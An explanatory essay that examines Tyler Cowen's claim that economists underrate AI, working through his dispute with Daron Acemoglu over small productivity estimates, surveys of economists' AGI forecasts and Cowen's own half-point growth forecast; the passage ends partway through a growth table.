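# Tyler Cowen's criticism of economists for underrating AI

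## Who Tyler Cowen is and what the complaint says

Tyler Cowen is an American economist at George Mason University in Virginia, and one of the best-known economists writing for the general public. He argues that most academic economists have been slow to see what artificial intelligence will do to the economy, and that AI will also change how economists do their own work. Yet he expects AI to add only about half a percentage point a year to American growth, far less than many people in the AI industry expect, so it isn't immediately obvious how his forecast fits with his complaint.

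### Cowen's work

Cowen grew up in New Jersey, played competitive chess in his youth, took a doctorate at Harvard and joined George Mason University in the late 1980s, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Tyler Cowen*. He is also faculty director of the university's Mercatus Center, a research centre that leans towards free markets. He and his colleague Alex Tabarrok write the blog Marginal Revolution, where Cowen has posted nearly every day since 2003, according to a Fortune (2026) profile. Much of what he has said about AI and economists first appeared there or in podcast interviews. A blog post about someone's paper is a quick reaction, written without a referee to make the blogger define his terms, so it is risky to put much weight on any single sentence.

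In his book *The Great Stagnation* (2011), Cowen argued that American growth had slowed because the country had used up its easy gains, such as cheap land and the big inventions of the early twentieth century. In *Average Is Over* (2013), he argued that intelligent machines would raise the pay of people who work well with them and leave many others behind. He had therefore spent years telling readers that recent technology had disappointed before he made the present argument. In the Niskanen Center's *Reviving capitalist dynamism, with Tyler Cowen* (2024), he and Brink Lindsey were still discussing whether the stagnation had ended. By that autumn he was speaking of it as over, and he counted AI among the advances that had followed.

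Cowen's longest statement of his views on AI and economics is *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*, published free online in March 2026. Announcing it on the blog Marginal Revolution, he stopped short of calling it a book. It has four chapters and about 40,000 words, all written by him, and comes with an AI model, Claude, that readers can question about the text. The marginal revolution was the arrival in the 1870s of marginalism, which explains choices and prices by the value of one more unit of something. Cowen (2026) gives the example of a farmer who already has two horses and so won't pay much for a third. The same reasoning explains why water is cheap and diamonds are expensive, although people need water to live. Most people already have plenty of water, so one more glass is worth little to them. In the last chapter, Cowen argues that this style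 of reasoning is losing its place in research, partly to machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data without being given a theory of them.

### Three claims in one complaint

The complaint contains three claims, and any one of them could be true while the other two are false.

One complaint is that economists think and write too little about AI, and above all about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term usually means AI that can match or surpass people at most intellectual tasks. For example, a system that could do the work of an accountant, a translator and a physicist about as well as they do would count. Definitions vary, and so has Cowen's own use of the term. In the 2026 book he gives two usual meanings: a machine that outdoes people at most intellectual work, or one that can do most jobs that need no physical labour. In April 2025, he had declared that OpenAI's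 newly released model o3 was already AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected at once, calling the argument "half-assed" in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy* (Marcus, 2025).

The complaint depends on how AGI is defined. If o3 counts, AGI has been on sale since the spring of 2025, and the complaint is that economists are neglecting a technology that already exists. If AGI means a program that can do most office jobs, the complaint is more that they are failing to anticipate it. The section on how economists treat AGI tests this claim.

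A second claim is that when economists do estimate the gains from AI, their standard modeling tools make the gains look too small. Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. GDP growth of 2% means that an economy that produced $100 of them last year produces $102 this year, after allowing for inflation. GDP leaves out some benefits. In Sana's 2026 podcast interview *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, Cowen gives the example of an employee who uses Claude to finish a four-hour memo in ten minutes and spends the rest of the time as leisure. The employee is better off, but GDP hasn't changed.

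When Joel Hellermark interviewed Cowen and asked about "0.5% growth" from AI, Cowen explained that he meant American growth of 2.5% a year instead of 2%. That is a rise of half a *percentage point*, or 25% of the old rate. A rise of 0.5 *percent* in a 2% growth rate would take it only to 2.01%, a change too small for statisticians to detect. People in this debate, Cowen included, often write "0.5%" when they mean half a percentage point.

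The other term is total factor productivity, or TFP: the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If a bakery with the same ovens and the same staff hours turns out 5% more bread because somebody has found a better schedule, its TFP has risen by 5%. For a whole country, economists get at TFP growth by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

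Suppose output grows by 2.3%, capital by 2.5% and hours worked by 0.5%, and that capital earns 40% of national income and labour the other 60%. Capital then accounts for 1.0 percentage point of the growth and labour for 0.3. The remaining 1.0 is growth in TFP, which economists usually use to measure technical progress, although strictly it is whatever growth capital and labour don't explain.

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) wrote that AI is partly an increase in labour, partly in capital and partly in TFP, but is not well described as any of them. He compared it to *Star Trek* technology that has landed in the backyard, and that people must now work out how to combine with everything else they do. He concluded that the standard growth models "will not give us reliable answers".

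Cowen's position is less one-sided than the complaint suggests, because an unreliable model can also predict too much growth, and some growth models predict far larger gains from AI than he expects. In a public conversation with him in 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought up a model by the Stanford economist Chad Jones, in which the main input to growth is population. Patel argued that adding a huge number of AI workers to the model's population yields explosive growth. Cowen replied that the model was "far too much a one-factor model" and predicted poorly. He pointed out that Renaissance Florence produced extraordinary art with about 60,000 people, and said he wasn't sure that even doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate. The claim that models understate AI therefore fits only some models. It best fits a paper by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate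 in economics, and the next section tests it against that paper.

The third claim is that economists must change their methods and the way they train students, because AI can now do much of what economists do, or do it differently. Evidence about growth rates has little bearing on this claim, because AI could transform how economists analyse data while adding very little to GDP, or the reverse. The section on why Cowen thinks economics itself must change assesses this claim.

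Acemoglu's work shows why it helps to keep the claims separate. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) is about AI's effects on productivity and inequality, so he can't fairly be accused of ignoring the subject. Cowen objects to his model. An economist could also use machine learning every day, which would satisfy the third claim, and still spend almost no time thinking about AGI.

### What Cowen has said about economists

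Cowen has criticized economists as a group less often than one might expect. He did so outright in one 2024 remark, but most of his other criticism is of a particular paper, a family of models or the neglect of a method. Readers largely have to infer the general complaint from these narrower criticisms.

The earliest of the pieces is a Marginal Revolution blog post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (April 2024). It attacks a single prominent paper, by Acemoglu, and takes its title from that paper. Among other things, Cowen objected that Acemoglu focused mostly on harmful new AI products and gave too little attention to good ones.

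Cowen made the broad remark in October 2024, at a conference in Berkeley on the study of progress. Patel had been pressing him on why billions of clever, tireless AI workers would not speed up growth enormously. Cowen answered that he sides with the experts in each field. He then said of economists and social scientists that "most of them are blind and asleep to the promise of strong AI". He called them "just out to lunch" and said he trusted the AI experts on that question.

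The rest of Cowen's answer narrows this harsh verdict considerably. He said the people who build AI "are basically totally wrong" about how fast new technologies spread, and on that question he trusts the scholars who study it, many of whom are economists. Earlier in the conversation he had also relied on Jones, whose model he rejects but whose expectations he shares. Jones was not predicting very rapid growth, and Cowen asked who he was to differ from the experts. His complaint, then, is that most economists underrate what AI will be able to do and how much it will matter over several decades, not that they underrate its effect on next year's GDP.

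Cowen also offered no evidence, such as a survey or a count of papers, for the word "most". That is forgivable in a live interview, but it leaves the claim as one well-placed observer's impression of his colleagues. He did have his own reason to be impressed by the technology. He had written a set of hard economics questions to test GPT-4, and Patel, who had seen them, doubted that he himself had answered any correctly. Cowen dropped the questions when o1, a newer OpenAI model, arrived, because they had become too easy. He told Patel he would not be shocked if some AI model regularly beat human experts at such questions in less than three years.

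In his February 2025 blog post on slow take-off, Cowen wrote out much of what he had told Patel. He criticises the growth models there but does not repeat the line about economists being asleep. That November he appeared on the finance podcast Odd Lots, in the episode *Tyler Cowen on Why AI Hasn't Changed the World Yet* (2025). According to a published summary, he attributed the delay in AI's effects mainly to established organisations that simply add it to their existing ways of working.

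In February 2026, Cowen appeared on EconTalk, Russ Roberts's economics podcast (Hoover Institution, 2026). He passed no judgment on economists there and defended some of their oldest ideas. When Roberts asked whether AI might throw most people out of work, Cowen answered with comparative advantage and Say's law, which holds that producing goods generates the income to buy them. He also remarked that "we have worse political models than economic models in general". His complaint was about universities. He wants a third of all course time to go on teaching students to use AI well, and he said the main obstacle is that "our own faculty don't know how to do this". That criticism applies to faculty across departments, including economics.

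The sentence that looks most like a second general verdict on economists is in Cowen's later online book, where he writes that, as of early 2026, "most economists have yet to notice" one research method. Benjamin Manning, Kehang Zhu and John Horton built a system in which language models play the people in an economic situation, such as the bidders at an auction. The system then uses the artificial results to estimate how changes in the situation would alter behaviour. Cowen thinks the work "stands a chance of being one of the most important breakthroughs in economics", though he also says that its usefulness remains to be seen. An economist could easily have missed that paper and still follow AI closely. The same chapter describes many economists who use AI, including Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who applied machine learning to defendants' mug shots to find out which facial features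 are associated with a judge's decision. The book is therefore mixed evidence, at best, that the profession is ignoring AI.

By May 2026 Cowen had turned to the format of the research paper. In a post that New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen is imagining that AI will kill the research papers* (2026) quotes at length, he imagines a macroeconomics paper with a button at the end that reruns it on the latest data, and a second button that has an AI try five other plausible versions of the analysis. He suggests that after enough reruns and variations, no single paper is authoritative, and one might as well build an AI "meta-paper" that answers any question on the subject.

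Two months later, Cowen interviewed Acemoglu on his series, Conversations with Tyler. He opened the episode, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), by calling Acemoglu "arguably the best-published" economist in the world. Cowen plainly respects the economist he has criticised most closely on AI. That criticism, unlike his remark in Berkeley, involves a published estimate whose assumptions anyone can check.

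## The dispute with Daron Acemoglu over small growth estimates

Acemoglu wrote *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* when others were forecasting very large gains. Goldman Sachs had predicted that AI would raise American productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade. The McKinsey Global Institute thought AI and other automation could add as much as 3.4 points a year to GDP growth in rich countries. Acemoglu estimated less than a tenth of a point a year. Many other academic economists expected far more than he did, according to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. So even if his estimate is badly wrong, that is not much evidence about economists in general.

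### How Acemoglu gets 0.66%

Acemoglu treats the economy as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. In his model, AI can raise productivity in four ways. It can take over a task from people, help people with a task they keep, improve a machine that already does a task, or make a new task possible. He estimates only the first two effects, so his result depends on how much existing work AI will make cheaper, and by how much.

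Acemoglu uses Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy from its effects on single tasks. He multiplies each improvement by the share of the economy it affects, then adds up the results. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and AI makes it 10% cheaper, the economy gains 0.2%.

Hulten's theorem leaves out what people do in response to a lower cost, but for small improvements the response hardly matters. Suppose a company buys 100 hours of translation at $100 an hour, and AI brings the price down to $86. The company saves $1,400 on the hours it was already buying, and the theorem includes this gain. The company also buys 7 more hours, which must be worth between $86 and $100 each to it, since it didn't want them at the old price. It gains about $7 an hour on those, or $49 in all, which the theorem leaves out.

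To estimate how much work AI could affect, Acemoglu used data from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had asked GPT-4 to rate more than 19,000 job tasks. He counted a task as exposed if AI could affect more than half of its activities. After weighting occupations by their total wages, he calculated that 20% of American work was exposed.

For much of that work, an AI system would cost more than it saved. Maja Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks within ten years, but they studied only computer vision, software that interprets images. Acemoglu applied their 23% to all exposed tasks, including writing and programming. He admits that this is "not an innocuous step" and says he had no better source. Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6% of the economy.

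The cost saving comes from two experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave office workers short writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT finished about 40% faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-service staff with an AI tool that suggested replies, and found that they resolved problems about 14% faster. The average is 27%. That is a saving on labour alone, and labour accounts for about 53.5% of costs in the relevant industries, so the saving on all costs is 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4%. The whole estimate is then:

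20% exposed × 23% worth automating × 14.4% average saving = 0.66% more TFP after ten years

GDP rises somewhat more because firms respond by investing. Acemoglu estimates a total increase over the decade of 1.16% in the simplest case and up to 1.56% with a large investment boom.

Acemoglu suspects that even 0.66% is too high. The experiments covered tasks with a clear measure of success, like giving instructions for boiling an egg, and he expects AI to do worse at tasks like finding the cause of a persistent cough. He guesses that such hard tasks make up a little over a quarter of the exposed work and will yield labour savings of only 7%. The table shows how much the estimate changes with the inputs. Its bottom row, which isn't one of Acemoglu's cases, applies his formula to the extreme assumption that firms automate all the exposed work within the decade.

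| Assumption | Share of the economy | Average cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's baseline | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Smaller savings on hard tasks | 3.3% easy, 1.3% hard | 14.4% easy, 3.7% hard | 0.53% |
| Adding an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster | 4.6% | 19.3% | 0.89% |
| Firms automate every exposed task | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |

The draft that Cowen read in April 2024 put the ten-year total at 0.71%, which became 0.66% in the published version. On Marginal Revolution, Cowen warned readers not to mistake the draft's figure for 0.71 percentage points a year, which he would have found plausible. An extra 0.71 points a year compounds to about 7.3% after ten years, so the growth Cowen found plausible was about ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

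It is hard to get 7.3% out of the formula with the evidence available in 2024, because even if firms automated every exposed task, they would have to save about 68% of the labour cost on each. Newer evidence changes the inputs a great deal, though. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 language models or no AI. Each extra year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. Merali put such results into Acemoglu's framework and, assuming that models keep improving and stay cheap to run, estimated a productivity gain of about 20% over a decade, some thirty times Acemoglu's figure.

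The 20% figure is also uncertain. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and the gain on those that required several steps with outside tools was too small to distinguish from zero. The participants had only a basic chatbot, which may have held those gains down. Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small changes, and 20% is not small. But Merali's result counts against Cowen's boldest claim, that the fault lay in Acemoglu's method and not in the estimate, because the same method can give a small or large answer depending on how good you think AI is and how fast it will improve.

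### Cowen's objections

Cowen's complaint about weak firms comes from trade economics. When a country opens up to imports, some of its least productive firms close, and their workers and customers move to more productive ones. Cowen expects AI to have a similar effect and objects that Acemoglu never considers it. Acemoglu leaves it out because he uses Hulten's theorem, which assumes that competitive markets have already put workers where they are most valuable, so moving a few of them gains almost nothing.

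In real markets, an extra hour of work adds more output at some firms than at others. Suppose it adds $60 at weak firms and $100 at strong ones, and that output averages $80 an hour across the economy. If AI moves 1% of all working hours from the weak firms to the strong ones, output rises by 0.5%, which is most of the total gain Acemoglu estimates. He says that he and Pascual Restrepo have a version of the model without perfect competition, and he asserts that using it does not materially change his results.

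There isn't much evidence yet on whether AI moves work in this way. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites Tania Babina and colleagues, who found that investment in AI made firms grow faster, especially the larger ones. That fits Cowen's story, but large firms are not always the most productive, and the finding doesn't show that weak firms closed. In the experiments Acemoglu used, the weaker workers gained the most, which is slight evidence for the opposite, at least for individuals. If AI helps weak firms in the same way, it could keep some of them in business.

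Cowen's argument is stronger for new goods, meaning products that did not exist before. His example was Character.ai, a service on which people chat with invented characters. In a hypothetical case, nobody would pay $50 for an AI language tutor, but 10 million people buy it at $20, and demand rises in a straight line as the price falls from $50 to $20. The buyers would have been willing to pay $35 on average, so the average buyer gets the tutor for $15 less than it is worth to him. This difference is called consumer surplus, and it totals $150 million across all buyers.

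Acemoglu's formula gives a gain of zero because it multiplies a cost saving by the product's existing share of the economy, and the tutor had no share. In the translation example, the theorem left out only the $49 gain on extra purchases, but every purchase of a new good is an extra purchase, so here it leaves out the whole gain.

A good reply to this is that GDP doesn't include consumer surplus. Statisticians would record the $200 million that people spent on the tutor, but if those people spent $200 million less on other things, GDP might hardly change. Measured growth could therefore be slow even with many delightful new apps. Cowen can't really dispute this, since he makes the same point with his example of an employee who finishes a memo early and enjoys the free time.

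But the reply doesn't work for new goods that businesses buy. A new design tool that lets an engineering firm produce more will show up in GDP and TFP. Babina and colleagues found that AI raised firms' growth mainly through product innovation. Some of that growth may have come at competitors' expense, but the finding suggests that a forecast based only on cost savings misses part of what GDP would record.

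Cowen also complains that the core model contains only one good. This matters little by itself, because Hulten's theorem works just as well with one good as with a thousand, and Acemoglu includes many industries in his highest GDP estimate. But a one-good model can't represent the introduction of new goods, so this complaint is the new-goods objection again.

Acemoglu grants that the gains from new tasks could in principle exceed all the cost savings he counts. He leaves them out partly because they are hard to measure and the exposure data don't cover them. He also thinks the AI industry is concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data, and that good new tasks may need new institutions and regulations first. Cowen replied that Acemoglu never argues that the gains from new tasks will be small. If a model assumes AI will do nothing new, he wrote, "I just don't see why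 it is worth doing such an exercise."

Acemoglu can fairly leave new tasks out of his estimate because they are hard to measure, but that doesn't justify calling the result a likely upper bound on AI's effects over the period. The effect of new tasks could be larger than everything he counted. His view of the industry's priorities would support a low forecast if it were right, but he attaches no number to it. History suggests that new tasks matter a great deal. On Conversations with Tyler in 2026, Acemoglu himself said that about 40% to 50% of the work Americans do today is related to the new tasks of the post-war period. Those tasks built up over many decades, so ten years of new tasks would account for much less.

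Where Acemoglu puts numbers on new tasks, he picks harmful ones. He draws on a study in which college students would have paid an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram, but also $19 a month to get everyone they knew off it, themselves included. From this he estimates about 36 cents of harm for each dollar of revenue. If AI added activity of this sort worth 2% of GDP, GDP would rise by 2% while welfare fell by 0.72%. He calls this very speculative. Cowen found the comparison far-fetched and asked whether he really had to use the image generator Midjourney just because his friends did. A 2% rise in GDP is also larger than any of the gains Acemoglu gets from cost savings, so by his own illustration, leaving out new tasks could make his GDP forecast much too low, even if the tasks do people no good.

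Acemoglu leaves out better science too, because he doubts that it will bring large gains within ten years. Cowen answered that if the gains come in years 10 to 15, the paper is misleading even though its wording is defensible. He also asked where science begins, and whether better software engineering would count. The formula already includes faster programming as a cost saving, but not what people go on to invent with the cheaper software.

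Growth theorists haven't settled how large those later gains might be. In its literature review, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites Chad Jones's argument that bottlenecks can prevent the acceleration one might expect from automating research. Bottlenecks are the slow or hard-to-automate parts of production that limit the gain from speeding up the rest. The review also describes another 2026 model in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Acemoglu can reasonably limit his estimate to ten years, but that means his 0.66% figure is no guide to AI's eventual effect.

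Finally, Cowen criticised Acemoglu's statement in the draft that TFP, not GDP, is what matters for consumers. Acemoglu meant only that GDP can exaggerate how much better off people are. If a country builds many data centres, its GDP rises, but people must consume less in the meantime to pay for them. Cowen objected that welfare is the sum of what consumers and producers gain, which TFP doesn't measure. Cowen is right, as the $150 million from the language tutor shows. In the published introduction, Acemoglu is more careful and claims only that the extra investment raises GDP without adding further to welfare. But in a footnote near the end, he still calls TFP gains the relevant numbers for consumers.

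### The conversation of July 2026

By the time the two met, Acemoglu had noticed that AI was speeding up. He told the Washington Post, in remarks quoted by MIT News, that there had been "an acceleration" around the turn of 2026 and that AI agents were much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. But in April, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported his view that widespread automation would not arrive in the next few years. In June, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) still gave his estimate as roughly 0.55%, the lower of the two figures in the 2024 draft. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that really huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI".

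Cowen and Acemoglu recorded their episode of Conversations with Tyler on 15 July. Cowen pointed to Anthropic's trillion-dollar valuation and how fast models were improving, and asked whether Acemoglu wanted to revise his estimates. Acemoglu said he would raise them "a little bit, but not radically". Models had advanced faster than he expected when he wrote the paper, but the applications built on them, which he thinks most firms need before they can use AI widely, had developed "pretty sluggishly". He said AI agents might change this within two or three years by giving small and medium-sized firms off-the-shelf software, but he expected progress to stay fairly slow.

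Acemoglu kept the method and said he would still want to bring the industry's "crazy estimates" down to earth. But in summarizing the method, he told Cowen that AI will contribute by doing new things as well as by making existing work cheaper. The 0.66% estimate includes only the savings on existing work, and Cowen had complained about that two years earlier.

Cowen didn't raise that complaint or any of his other objections to the model, but argued from history instead. He said that productivity growth rose by at least half a percentage point during the computer boom of 1995 to 1998, and that he would be shocked if AI did not do at least as much. He also said that he completely rejected the "crazy utopian or dystopian estimates", so he and Acemoglu both reject the wilder forecasts.

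Acemoglu said that half a point "would be an amazing thing" and that he wished it were so. When Cowen pressed him for a prediction, he answered that businesses had spent the previous 20 years making the investments behind the boom. Productivity growth was not especially fast over the whole period from about 1980 to 2008. He expects the same pattern from 2024 to 2034, with "one or two years of very rapid growth".

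Acemoglu never gave a new figure, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how he and Cowen differ. An extra half a percentage point of annual growth adds 0.5% to 1% to productivity if it lasts one or two years, which is close to Acemoglu's original estimate, and about 5% if it lasts ten. Much of the disagreement is about how long a boom would last. Cowen did not respond to the point about earlier investment and asked about life expectancy instead. He could have replied that firms already own many of the computers, networks and data that AI needs, so the wait might be shorter this time.

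## How economists treat AGI, and how Cowen's own forecast compares

Acemoglu is only one economist, and Cowen said in Berkeley that most economists were asleep to strong AI. He could have meant that they ignore AGI, or that they have considered it and wrongly expect modest effects. An economist who has studied AGI and expects little growth from it isn't asleep, even if he is mistaken. So it helps to look at whether economists pay attention to AGI separately from what they believe about it.

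### Are economists paying attention?

There are few good figures on how economists treat AGI. *What are the Nobel & Clark laureates saying about AI?*, an unsigned website from AIEcon Paper, lists 55 papers on AI from 2021 to 2026 by Nobel laureates in economics and winners of the Clark Medal, the main American prize for younger economists. Only 18 laureates wrote any, and two of them account for 29 of the papers. This suggests that few laureates are interested in AI, but many are retired, and a paper about AI may not be about AGI.

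A conference that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) hosted at Stanford in September 2025 is better evidence. The NBER circulates much of American economists' new work. Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek (2026), who edited the resulting book, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, asked participants to assume that AI soon becomes what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He means millions of systems that match the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work and run 10 to 100 times faster. This is well beyond either definition of AGI in Cowen's book.

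The book's sixteen studies take that assumption seriously. In one, Ben Jones shows how physical experiments and regulatory approval would hold back research even if machine intelligence were unlimited. In another, Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu's frequent co-author, models an economy in which workers' share of income approaches zero. These economists clearly recognise the possibility of strong AI, but the organisers had to ask for the papers. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recall in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that Brynjolfsson opened the conference by telling economists to "radically increase our attention to AI". These three leading specialists were making much the same complaint as Cowen, nearly a year after his remark.

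In July 2026 the three editors and Tom Cunningham of METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, published a short statement called "We Must Act Now", which Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) printed in full. The statement begins "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and raises the possibility of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. The signatories mention large-scale job losses as one risk, and they want economists and policymakers to study the effects now and steer AI towards complementing people.

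Lichtenberg (2026) described the first signatories as more than 200 economists. The organisers' release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), describes them more carefully as economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026) reported that more than half were economists. PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers* counted ten signatories affiliated with Anthropic and six with OpenAI. Within days, the total number of signatories was near 2,000.

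Cowen and Acemoglu both signed the statement, which is about what AI "may" and "could" do. Someone could sign it while expecting very little extra growth in the next ten years, so the signatures are evidence of concern but not of any particular forecast. Signing a statement also takes much less time than writing a paper, which takes a year or more.

Much of this activity comes from the same few people. Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek edited the book, helped to organise the statement and wrote *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), which sets out nine "Grand Challenges" for the field. A small group can write many papers and gather many signatures while most of their colleagues carry on as before.

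John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution thinks economists already give AI plenty of attention. On a Cato Institute podcast he criticised the statement and said that "the outpouring of papers on what might AI do is enormous". He doesn't much admire the papers, because he thinks economists are bad at predicting the effects of completely new technologies. An economist who expects AI to be enormously important, as Cochrane does, could reasonably leave AGI alone because they doubt that anyone can learn much by writing papers about it before it arrives.

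Joel Becker, who worked in academic economics before the pandemic, has an impression closer to Cowen's. In *Economists, mobilize*, he compares talking to economists about AI to his experience in March 2020, when he flew home to London in a mask and gloves and his family laughed at him for being too cautious.

Nearly all the firm evidence here is newer than Cowen's October 2024 remark, so it can't show that he was wrong at the time. By 2026, though, "blind and asleep" was a poor description of the economists who study growth and technology. It may still have fit many economists in other fields, but nobody has done the survey that would settle this.

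### What economists believe

The evidence on what economists believe is much better. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average.

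The respondents first gave their best forecasts for the American economy. They then gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030, and forecast the economy again under each. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, which meets most definitions of AGI, AI surpasses people at most intellectual and physical work, robots can help in any home or factory, and research that used to take years takes months or days. An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, but the respondents didn't have to assume that anyone was using the AI.

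On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows the median forecasts of annual GDP growth.

| Group | Late 2020s, best forecast | Late 2020s, rapid AI progress | Late 2040s, best forecast | Late 2040s, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
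| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Cowen trusts the AI experts over the economists on what AI will be able to do, but in this survey the two groups hardly differ on that. The economists gave a combined probability of 61% to moderate or rapid progress, and the AI experts gave 62%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The groups disagree more about how very capable AI would affect the economy. In the rapid scenario, the AI experts expect growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s, while the economists expect 3.5%.

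The economists also disagree with one another about this, and each is unsure. In the rapid scenario, their typical range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues calculated that only about 5% of the variation in the forecasts came from differences about AI's abilities. Knowing exactly how good AI will be in 2030 would therefore barely narrow the economists' forecasts. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow adoption, and they compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and energy.

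The survey is much weaker evidence about the profession as a whole. The researchers looked mainly for economists who study AI, growth or technology, and only two of the 69 came from their list of especially well-known ones. They contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds, and about 3% completed the survey. Economists willing to spend eight hours forecasting the effects of AI are probably more interested in it than other economists. The researchers adjusted the results for experience and location, but they couldn't adjust for interest in AI.

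Some prominent economists outside the survey hold similar views. According to Conversable Economist (2026), Chad Jones, whose growth model Cowen had rejected, calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. In the Kent Clark Center's poll *AI and Growth*, Olivier Blanchard thought it more likely than not that AI would raise productivity growth by "0.5% or more", presumably meaning percentage points.

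### Cowen's half a percentage point

Cowen's own forecast is about the same as the median economist's. At an AI conference in May 2026, he repeated his forecast that AI would raise American growth from 2% to 2.5% a year, according to *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The extra half a point would make output about 5% larger after ten years and about 16% larger after thirty, so America would be as rich in 30 years as it otherwise would be in 37.

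His main reason, given at the same event, is that government, higher education, healthcare and nonprofits, which he estimates make up 40% to 50% of GDP, will be "very slow to adjust". If these sectors are half of the economy and keep growing at 2%, the other half would have to grow at 18% for the whole economy to grow at 10%. This is a good argument against the wilder forecasts, but it doesn't justify one as low as 2.5%. If the other half grew at 6%, the whole economy would grow at 4%.

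The slow sectors also tend to become a larger part of the economy over time, which economists call cost disease, or the Baumol-Bowen effect. Suppose each of 100 workers can make 10 shirts a day or look after one patient, and people always want 10 shirts for each day of care. Half of the workers make shirts and half are carers. If AI doubles the number of shirts a worker can make, fewer shirtmakers are needed, so some become carers, until there are about 67 carers and 33 shirtmakers. The economy then produces 33% more of both shirts and care.

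If AI doubles each shirtmaker's output again, there will be 80 carers, and total output will rise by only 20%. A third doubling adds 11%. Care keeps getting more expensive compared with shirts, because carers' pay has to keep up with what they could earn making shirts. Soon nearly all work and spending is on care, which AI hasn't improved. The effect is weaker if people are happy to buy more shirts instead of more care, and it disappears if AI can also provide care.

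Cowen also argues that people become more of a bottleneck as AI gets better. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the Food and Drug Administration would still have to approve them, so the number of new drugs would depend on how fast the agency worked. He borrows the O-ring model, in which a team performs only as well as its worst member. Once AI is better than the people it works with, they are the worst members, and improving the AI further achieves little.

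Some of his other reasons are historical. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, though he expects AI to be faster. American growth has also stayed close to 2% a year through enormous changes in technology, and he says he can't fully explain why. In an interview summarised by TBPN Digest (2025), he said that many organisations still haven't adopted simple improvements to workplace culture that economists identified decades ago.

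He also wrote in February 2025 that market prices did not imply a very rapid transformation. That argument has held up less well, since by July 2026 he was citing Anthropic's trillion-dollar valuation to Acemoglu. Such a valuation shows that investors expect a great deal from AI, though not that they expect the whole economy to grow very rapidly.

None of these reasons yields the half-point figure, which Cowen calls "very much a guess". He says his view does not come from pessimism about what AI models will be able to do.

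### Economists and technologists who expect more

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas are as impressed by AI as Cowen is. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they write that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. They call growth of 4% to 5% a year "a much more reasonable baseline" for the next 10 to 15 years than 10% or more, which they consider extremely unlikely, though they insist that this isn't a forecast. Growth of 4% to 5% would be two to three percentage points above the recent trend, which is four to six times the boost that Cowen expects.

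Moll and Imas suggest asking how much richer you expect people to be in 15 years and working out the growth rate from that. The table starts with several growth forecasts and shows how much richer each would make people in 15 years. The last two forecasts come from the technology world. Amodei has said AI could push growth to 10% or 15%, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that it could reach 30% a year or more.

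| Source | Annual growth | Size of the economy after 15 years (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 2% | 135 |
| Cowen | 2.5% | 145 |
| Moll and Imas | 4% to 5% | 180 to 208 |
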